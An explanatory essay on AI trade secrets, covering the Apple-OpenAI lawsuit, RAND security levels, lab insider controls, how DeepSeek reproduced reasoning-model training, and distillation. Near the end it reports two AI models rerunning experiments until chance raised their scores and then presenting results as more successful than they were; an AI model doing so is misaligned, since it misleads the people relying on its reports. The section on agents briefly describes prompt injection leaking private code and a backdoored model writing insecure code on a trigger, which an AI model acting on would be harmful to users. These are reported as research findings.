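Apple had offered not to seek an immediate injunction if OpenAI accepted five conditions. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI agreed to stop any access to Apple's information, halt any use or disclosure of it, and preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on letting Apple inspect devices and accounts, or on a search of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would have had reason to refuse even if innocent, because the search could show a competitor what it was building.

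Judge Edward Davila faced the same problem when Apple asked for evidence early. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes his order of 13 October. He told the defendants to hand over copies they had already made of devices, and the guides and scripts they used to interview Apple candidates for hardware jobs. He also let Apple question Liu and Tan under oath. But he refused to give Apple all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries at this stage. He said OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous."

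According to the order, Apple's expert examined Liu's devices and concluded that he used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026. The defendants' expert also examined them and found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, since an engineer can open a file and learn from it without pasting it into a chatbot. Davila did not resolve the disagreement.

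At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He called Apple's proposed inspection of every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask," according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to collect copies of the contents of fourteen employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). If OpenAI is telling the truth about not having the secrets, it gives up very little by agreeing to this. Later that month Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests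 for OpenAI information* (2026).

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the employee did roughly what Stöltzel did in 1720, when he returned to Meissen with pieces he had made in Vienna.

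The case may never reach a verdict. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Waymo and Uber settled their suit over self-driving technology in 2018, and that Apple and the chip startup Rivos settled theirs in 2024. Settlements save the companies money but don't clarify what engineers may use in their next job.

### How many people move

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees were working at OpenAI when Apple sued, and that they came partly for better pay. Apple has accused Tan, Liu and at least eleven others, or about 3 percent of that group. At the October hearing, Apple's lawyer said that OpenAI had "a few bad apples," not 400.

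Even if every accusation is true, most people who moved apparently took nothing that Apple could detect. But when many people leave, even a small individual risk makes it likely that someone will take confidential material. If each departing employee has a 3 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one in a group of eight does is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22 percent. In a group of fifty, it is about 78 percent. The real share could be lower than 3 percent, because Apple has proved nothing yet, or higher, because people who take information only in their memory leave no trace.

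There are few good figures on how many people move between the leading AI labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. These ratios don't show how many people moved, and they partly reflect size, since a large lab has more people who could leave for a small one. Still, a lab that gains eight engineers from a rival for each one it loses will probably learn more about the rival than the rival learns about it.

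### Should engineers be free to move?

California law lets employees leave for a competitor, and that approach has a good record. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that it is partly why Silicon Valley grew up there. He thinks hiring hundreds of people from Apple is legal, but that it would be a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI used them. The freedom to leave also helps researchers who think their employer is behaving recklessly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a strict noncompete could have delayed them by a year or more.

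Companies in California have spent enormous sums on AI research despite the state's ban on noncompete agreements, so the risk of staff taking results to a competitor can't deter investment very much. That risk is the usual objection to free movement, but a better one is that free movement shortens a lab's lead over its competitors. A lab that is a year ahead can spend a few months testing a dangerous model before releasing it, but may feel that it can't if departing staff cut its lead to three months. Free movement also spreads knowledge of how to test models and make them safer, so its overall effect on safety could go either way.

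Michigan began enforcing noncompetes in 1985, apparently because legislators repealed the old ban by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then became less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was stronger for inventors in narrow technical fields, so noncompetes would presumably have a similar effect on AI researchers who specialize in one stage of training. The study doesn't show whether employers' secrets lasted longer as a result.

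Where noncompetes are illegal, trade secret lawsuits may still deter some engineers from joining competitors. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are suing both competitors and former employees. A company can lose such a case and still make its other engineers nervous about leaving. The risk is greatest for people whose new employer doesn't support them. Liu and Tan are defending themselves alongside OpenAI, while Li still had to answer xAI's separate suit after OpenAI had won its own case.

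## How AI labs protect weights and know-how from their own staff

A lawsuit like Apple's begins after the information has left. Labs also try to stop their staff from taking it. The usual scale for how well they do this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each level should stop.

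### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access |
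| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A lab at SL2 keeps its weights encrypted on guarded servers and requires staff to log in with hardware keys, but one of its own engineers may still be able to copy the file. SL3 is the first level that covers disgruntled employees. RAND groups them with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against and belongs at SL4 or SL5. Such services sometimes train people before they apply for a job at a lab.

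The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for AI data centers.

### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

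Anthropic's best-known security commitment was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2025, the only insiders its security standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On 14 May, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a new model, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its list of changes to the policy.

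The change was significant for insider risk because, under the amended footnote, Anthropic promised controls only on "basic insider risk," meaning risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore did not cover the engineers best placed to steal the weights. It was better for Anthropic to admit this than to claim a protection it did not have. But a standard does little to constrain a company that can loosen it a week before having to meet it.

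In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole structure of its RSP. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. But Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

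Anthropic presents its stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once models can replace a lab's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, labs have security roughly equal to SL4 and controls strong enough that even a malicious chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to adopt either measure unilaterally, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

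Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so for most dangerous capabilities the framework does not recommend protecting models from Google's own engineers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for highly capable models, including limits on who has access, but does not tie them to a RAND security level, so it is hard to tell which insiders the controls should stop. In 2023 OpenAI told VentureBeat, for the article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that outsiders used its best models only through an online interface so that the weights and source code stayed under control. This arrangement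 does not keep employees away from the weights, as it does customers.

### Stopping one person from copying the weights

The simplest protection is to require a second person's approval. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Anyone who wants to copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Under a similar ASL-3 plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval.

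Requiring a colleague's approval should stop a lone thief, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's laptop. Like Meissen's divided recipe, it is much weaker against two colleagues who plan to leave together. A busy colleague may also approve a request without reading it. SL4 therefore adds a delay of about 24 hours before changes to the most sensitive code take effect, so that others have time to object.

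A lab can also limit how many people have access to the weights. RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its experts wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or impractical. Most staff don't need to read the weights, because they can do their work by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access, so labs would have to rebuild those tools.

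Secure hardware protects the weights from the people who run the servers. In confidential computing, the chip encrypts the weights with a key that never leaves a protected area. The chip runs only code that auditors have approved, and that code can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. An administrator who copied the server's storage would get only encrypted data. When RAND wrote its report, confidential computing on AI chips was new and did not protect the weights from someone who could physically tamper with the chip.

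### A rate limit protects a terabyte but not a page

Weights are large, so a lab can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves. Suppose the weight file is 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the lab lets out no more than 1 gigabyte a day:

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

The thief would need almost three years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

A thief could cut the time to 250 days by copying the weights at 4 bits each instead of 16, since models often still work well at that precision. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the full size, which brings the time down to 100 days.

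RAND's own examples of limits are 400 kilobytes an hour for a server, or 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 approved researchers. The table compares these with the limit of 1 gigabyte a day, counting a page of text as 3 kilobytes.

| Limit | Full weights (1 TB) | Useful tenth (100 GB) | One page of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 100 days | 0.3 seconds |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years | 27 seconds |
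| 1 GB a month, one researcher | 83 years | 8 years | Well within the quota |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 researchers together | 20 months | 2 months | Well within the quota |

Two months is a short time, so individual quotas need a limit on the total as well. RAND suggests letting out less than 1 percent of the size of the weights each year. For a 1-terabyte model that is 10 gigabytes, which one researcher could use up in ten months. RAND's example figures would therefore suit only a much larger model.

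RAND's experts disagreed strongly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate research. The limits are hard to apply to servers that answer the public. A million customers who each receive 1,000 words a day together download about 6 gigabytes of text daily, so a lab would have to spread those customers over many machines, each with its own limit. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so SL4 bans personal devices near the weights and blocks or removes USB ports.

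A training insight can fit on one page. It might be a ratio for mixing data, a change to the model's design, or the news that a promising method fails. No practical limit on data transfers would stop an engineer from sending something that short, and the engineer could also just remember it, like Meissen's 9:9:3 ratio.

### Guarding what people know

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five parallel levels for protecting know-how, developed with the help of 20 experts. Workshop participants thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The experts also rated some routes, including approaching former employees, as feasible for the least capable attackers, such as an amateur with $1,000 who couldn't break into a secure data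 center.

Their main defense is compartmentalization. At the second level, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. At the third, each project has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. At the fourth, each project has separate encryption keys. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, the company restricts travel, and staff may have to live on site. Augustus tried something close to the fifth level at the Albrechtsburg.

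OpenAI was using a milder version by 2025. In July of that year, the Financial Times reported that the company put sensitive projects inside "tents." While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, o1, staff had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the project in a shared office. The company also kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. In 2024, Anthropic planned similar controls, with several levels of clearance for information such as training techniques and settings.

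A researcher who leaves a compartmentalized lab should take away only part of its know-how, but somebody has to combine the parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that separating staff completely is particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need ideas from several areas. Stölzel had to know both halves of Meissen's recipe for much the same reason.

Access logs record who opened a file, which may deter a thief and helps investigators afterward. But somebody has to read them, and Google had logged Ding's uploads for months before it searched his past activity. Anthropic's plan to have AI read everything might catch someone like Ding much sooner, unless it produces so many false alarms that people stop checking them. At SL4, the hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs, so an administrator can't erase the traces.

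A lab can also trace leaked know-how by giving each team a slightly different version of a training recipe and watching for one of the versions outside the company. It would have to choose differences that don't spoil its own experiments.

Vetting comes earlier, when a lab decides whom to trust. At SL3 every employee has a background check, and people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest, so in most cases presumably nobody had. Vetting is also poor at predicting who will change. A background check on Stölzel when he joined in 1707 would probably have found nothing against him.

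### Should labs be more secretive?

Theft by states is the best reason for stricter controls. A commercial lab can't match an intelligence agency's budget, and the agency can cheaply reuse tools it has already developed. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so the small number of known thefts from AI labs is weak evidence that labs are safe.

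However, this argument mostly supports guarding the weights, which a thief can use immediately. The measures that protect them, such as secure hardware and rate limits, don't have to stop researchers from talking to each other. A lab could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its know-how, an option that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention themselves.

The main argument for protecting know-how is that it preserves a lead that a careful lab could use to work on safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or cut it to about a third each year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of a lab's insights might therefore need only a third as much computing power to catch up. How much this helps depends on whether the rival has the chips,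 data and engineers to use the insights. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently.

It also depends on whether the leading lab spends its time on testing or on extending its lead. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Secrecy could help a lab keep more of its lead during a pause, but nothing obliges a lab with good secrets to pause.

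The most obvious drawback of strict measures is that they slow research. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally did not dispute either this drawback or the danger that the measures address, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. The Berlin porcelain factory got new colors and cheaper dishes after it made its arcanists share what they knew, so the loss from keeping researchers apart could be large. It is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the ideas that researchers would have had if they had been allowed to talk to each other.

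Outside scrutiny would suffer too, because at SL4 third parties may never have access to the weights. Independent researchers who want to look inside a model for signs of deception, rather than just test its answers, could do only what the lab's interface allowed. A good interface could allow a lot, and a lab could also hire outside experts to work in its secure rooms. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some details removed. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. This is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers can see what Anthropic has removed.

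The effect on whistleblowers is more worrying. At the fourth level for know-how, the lab analyzes staff members' travel, meetings and messages, reviews what they publish, and makes some of them report personal relationships. An engineer who collects documents and meets outsiders in private might be preparing to sell secrets or to warn a regulator. RAND warns that a spy may try to win over an employee who wants slower AI progress by pretending to share that view. This is sound security advice, but it also gives a lab a reason to suspect employees with sincere concerns.

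In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity under their confidentiality agreements if they criticized the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

Defenders of strict security can reply that it is compatible with protecting whistleblowers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such protection from the second level up. RAND's SL4 includes instructions for going outside the company to report illegitimate access, for example by contacting the FBI if a senior official is involved. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, which it expanded in 2026 to let employees ask informally about possible breaches of its safety policy. These protections are least reliable when the accused person runs the company, as Count Hoym did at Meissen.

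### Do AI agents count as insiders?

AI agents now write much of the code at the leading labs, which should in one respect make secrets easier to keep. If ten people and a thousand agents can do the work of five hundred people, far fewer humans need to know how the next model works, and the odds of keeping the secret improve greatly under the formula used for Meissen. An agent can't resign and join a competitor, and its loyalty doesn't depend on being paid on time. A lab can also record everything an agent does, which would be intolerable for a human employee.

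An AI agent may have access to far more than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase could reveal one team's methods to another through its suggestions. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's assistant leak source code and passwords from private projects. A lab can reduce this risk by giving each agent only the permissions of the person it works for, though this makes the agent less useful for work that crosses compartments.

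The assumption that insiders act independently also fails for agents. A thousand copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a way to mislead one can probably mislead the rest. Someone could also have tampered with the model's training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code when told that the year had changed. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Two-person approval offers little protection if both approvers are copies of the same model.

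Agents probably reduce the number of people a lab has to trust, but the lab must still trust those who train the agents, set their permissions and read their logs. Any one of these people could do more damage than an ordinary engineer, which may be why Anthropic's recommendations for the industry extend to the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

Agents may also make the weights more revealing. If a lab trains a model on its own code and research notes, some of its know-how ends up in the weight file, and a thief might extract it by questioning the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the use of sensitive methods as training data. Even without such data, a model that can do AI research would help a thief train the next one.

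## How reasoning-model training spread between labs, 2024–2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of the model it had developed inside a "tent," and kept the training method secret. In January 2025, at most 141 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, with a paper explaining its training method. There is no public evidence that anyone who had worked on o1 took its method to DeepSeek.

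Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the USA Math Olympiad, and that large-scale reinforcement learning taught it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm and hid the full chain of thought from users. Competitors therefore knew the type of method that worked but could not read the full reasoning it produced.

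### Scoring answers against each other

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to the same math problem, and a simple program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, the program runs tests on the code. The model earns a separate reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.

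The training program then compares each reward with the others in the group. If answer *i* earned the reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first and last are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1, −1, −1, +1. The program then adjusts the weights to make the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

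If only one of the four answers is right, it scores +1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The method works best on a model that is already fairly good. DeepSeek started from its own V3-Base, which got 15.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and had it write 16 answers to each training question. A model with a 15.6 percent chance of solving a question on each try has a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.844^16) of getting at least one of 16 answers right. If its chance on each try is only 1 percent, its chance of getting at least one right falls to 15 percent, and the lab uses most of its computing power on questions that do not improve the model.

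After 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen to 77.9 percent. Its answers had become much longer, and it had started to check and revise its own work without anyone showing it how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, about 800,000 further examples and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but it followed instructions much better.

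### What a reader of the paper still had to find out

The scoring formula is short, but a lab also needs the right settings. Guo and colleagues compared their method with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, on a set of math problems. PPO did considerably worse when one of its settings was 0.95, the default in most free versions of the software, but nearly caught up when the setting was 1.0. A lab that tried PPO might have overlooked this setting, much as Collins's laser builders overlooked the inductance of a transformer, and decided that the whole approach was disappointing.

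Setting too tight a limit on how far the model could move in one update made the model worse, while too loose a limit could make training unstable. In the last round, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because using them for longer might teach the model to raise its scores without giving better answers.

DeepSeek expanded the paper after its first release, so readers in January 2025 probably had fewer of these details. Even the longer version doesn't make clear exactly which questions R1-Zero was trained on. Its training took 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions in total. Guo and colleagues write that this was 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies about 208,000 different questions. But their table of training data lists fewer than 90,000 in math, programming, science and logic, so R1-Zero may have used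 a different set from R1.

The people who chose the settings mostly stayed at DeepSeek. The expanded paper marks contributors who have left the company, and none of the 18 core contributors is marked.

Still, readers were much better off than French potters with d'Entrecolles's published account, because DeepSeek also let anyone download its models. A lab without a good base model could start from DeepSeek's, whereas the potters still had to find their own kaolin. A lab could also skip the reinforcement learning and train its model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek did with several smaller models, which then reasoned better than before.

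### How DeepSeek could have learned the method

DeepSeek probably independently worked out much of how to train reasoning models. Its researchers published the group-scoring formula in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Guo and colleagues credit one of them, Junxiao Song, with proposing the formula and introducing rule-based rewards for math. The other ingredients were also public. PPO dates from 2017. By 2022, OpenAI had explained how it used reinforcement learning to train models from human feedback, and researchers had shown that models solve more problems when they write out their steps.

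The interval of 141 days or less therefore makes the secret look easier to copy than it was. DeepSeek already had an important part of the method before OpenAI's announcement in September, and would have needed longer if it had started from nothing then.

OpenAI's announcement may still have saved DeepSeek a lot of time. A lab with dozens of research ideas and limited chips has to decide which idea deserves a large experiment, and OpenAI had just reported that one of them worked. Du Paquier had started with a similar advantage over Böttger.

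Contact between staff is harder to assess. Researchers from different companies meet at conferences and know each other from university. A remark that the intermediate steps don't need grading, for example, could have saved DeepSeek months of experiments and left no trace. R1 can be explained without such a leak, but one may still have happened.

DeepSeek might also have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation could not easily account for R1-Zero, because its reinforcement learning used rewards from a simple program and included no written solutions to imitate. OpenAI had also hidden the part of o1's output most useful to copy. Distillation is more plausible for R1, which learned from written examples. However, Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's own models wrote the reasoning examples and that the team kept only those with correct answers.

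Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages they collected to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of its initial training. That denial covers only one phase, but they also write that V3-Base's training data consisted entirely of ordinary web pages and e-books.

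### The distillation accusations of 2026

American companies and officials have been less willing to credit DeepSeek with the work. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack," citing a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. Guo and colleagues admit to much less than that about V3-Base, since a company can pick up another model's answers from the web without attacking anyone.

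OpenAI had sent the same committee a memo on 12 February. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways around its access restrictions. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" of collecting its models' output and said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after R1 came out, but the memo was mainly about DeepSeek's work on R1's successors.

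Eleven days later, Anthropic published more detailed accusations against three Chinese companies. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
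| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, and understanding of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

DeepSeek accounts for about 1 percent of the total. For comparison, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training (10,400 updates of 512 answers each). But a few exchanges can be valuable if they contain the right material. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would have given it chains of thought to train on. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and so could have used Claude's judgment on questions that a simple program can't check.

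Anthropic did not date the campaigns or connect them with R1. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check this claim because it did not publish the technical data it used. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China. The accusations may still be true, and OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek.

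The companies could also argue in their defense that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service and through accounts that disguise who they are. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where the offense ends and standard industry practice begins. A customer who trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers is doing much the same thing, technically, as MiniMax allegedly did.

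Whether or not the rules allow it, distillation lets a lab train a model on the answers of a competitor's better model without learning how the competitor trained it. Augustus couldn't use his cups to make porcelain without learning how it was made. Controls that keep employees away from the weights don't prevent distillation, because the competitor has to sell its model's answers.

A lab that relies on distillation has to keep returning to its rivals' newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copies can also be weaker than they look. According to the security association ASIS, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distilled products could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Such products put pressure on American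 companies' prices, but his wording suggests that he did not think they were equally good at everything.

### How long a secret method keeps its value

AI labs think their methods are worth hiding. When the evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying this was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

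The value of a method falls as other labs find their own ways to save computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If a secret method cuts a lab's needs by a factor of *k*, a rival improving at that rate makes up the difference in

12 × ln *k* ÷ ln 6 months

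The table compares this with the slower estimate that RAND used, in which the computing power needed halves every eight months.

| Computing power the secret saves | Time to make it up at sixfold a year | Time if needs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Half (*k* = 2) | 4.6 months | 8 months |
| Two thirds (*k* = 3) | 7.4 months | 12.7 months |
| Five sixths (*k* = 6) | 12 months | 20.7 months |
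| Nine tenths (*k* = 10) | 15.4 months | 26.6 months |

By this reckoning, 141 days is long enough to make up for a method that halves the computing power needed. OpenAI's method probably gave a larger advantage than that. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. If DeepSeek closed a gap of that size in under five months, its earlier research had probably given it a head start.

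The calculation assumes that a rival catches up without learning the secret and that the lab with the secret makes no further discoveries. A lab that finds something new every few months can stay ahead even though each discovery soon loses its value.

The sixfold figure may also be too high for some rivals. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a rival would need about 13 months to make up for a secret that halves the computing power needed. But they worked on a tiny scale and studied only initial training, so the figure leaves out what labs have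 gained from reinforcement learning.

Their result also bears on what a departing employee could take. Data gave the larger gain, and a person who remembers how a lab filters its data still has to collect and process it again. Knowledge of a better model design is easier to use, though perhaps not for a small company. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help only a little in small training runs but much more in large ones. A startup that tested a stolen method on a few chips might wrongly conclude that it was worthless.

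### How much computing power a rival would need

Large training runs may be cheaper than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which many companies and most governments could raise.

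In *backslashN's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Some of those proposals assume that labs can safely publish their methods because only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more.

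A single training run is also a small part of what a leading lab spends. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 70 runs at $140 million each. Much of this presumably goes on serving customers, but a lab also has to pay for experiments that fail. Someone who steals the final method avoids paying for the failures behind it, but still has to pay for experiments to find the next improvement.

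The gap between open and closed models is another rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with downloadable weights is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. The gap may be different in other fields. Besides secrecy, it depends on who has more chips, how much the open developers learn by distillation, and how long each company waits before releasing a model.

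### Can AI rediscover a secret method?

If AI could reinvent any method from a hint that it exists, secrecy would soon be nearly useless. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, using a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent something that beat an existing method. Neither model had internet access or had seen the human researchers' paper on the technique.

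GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, then presented their work as more successful than it was. A lab using them to rediscover a competitor's secret would have had to check everything they reported.

The paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the technique from memory and got the highest score of the models tested. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. Benckgraff's son-in-law had much the same problem with his written arcanum.

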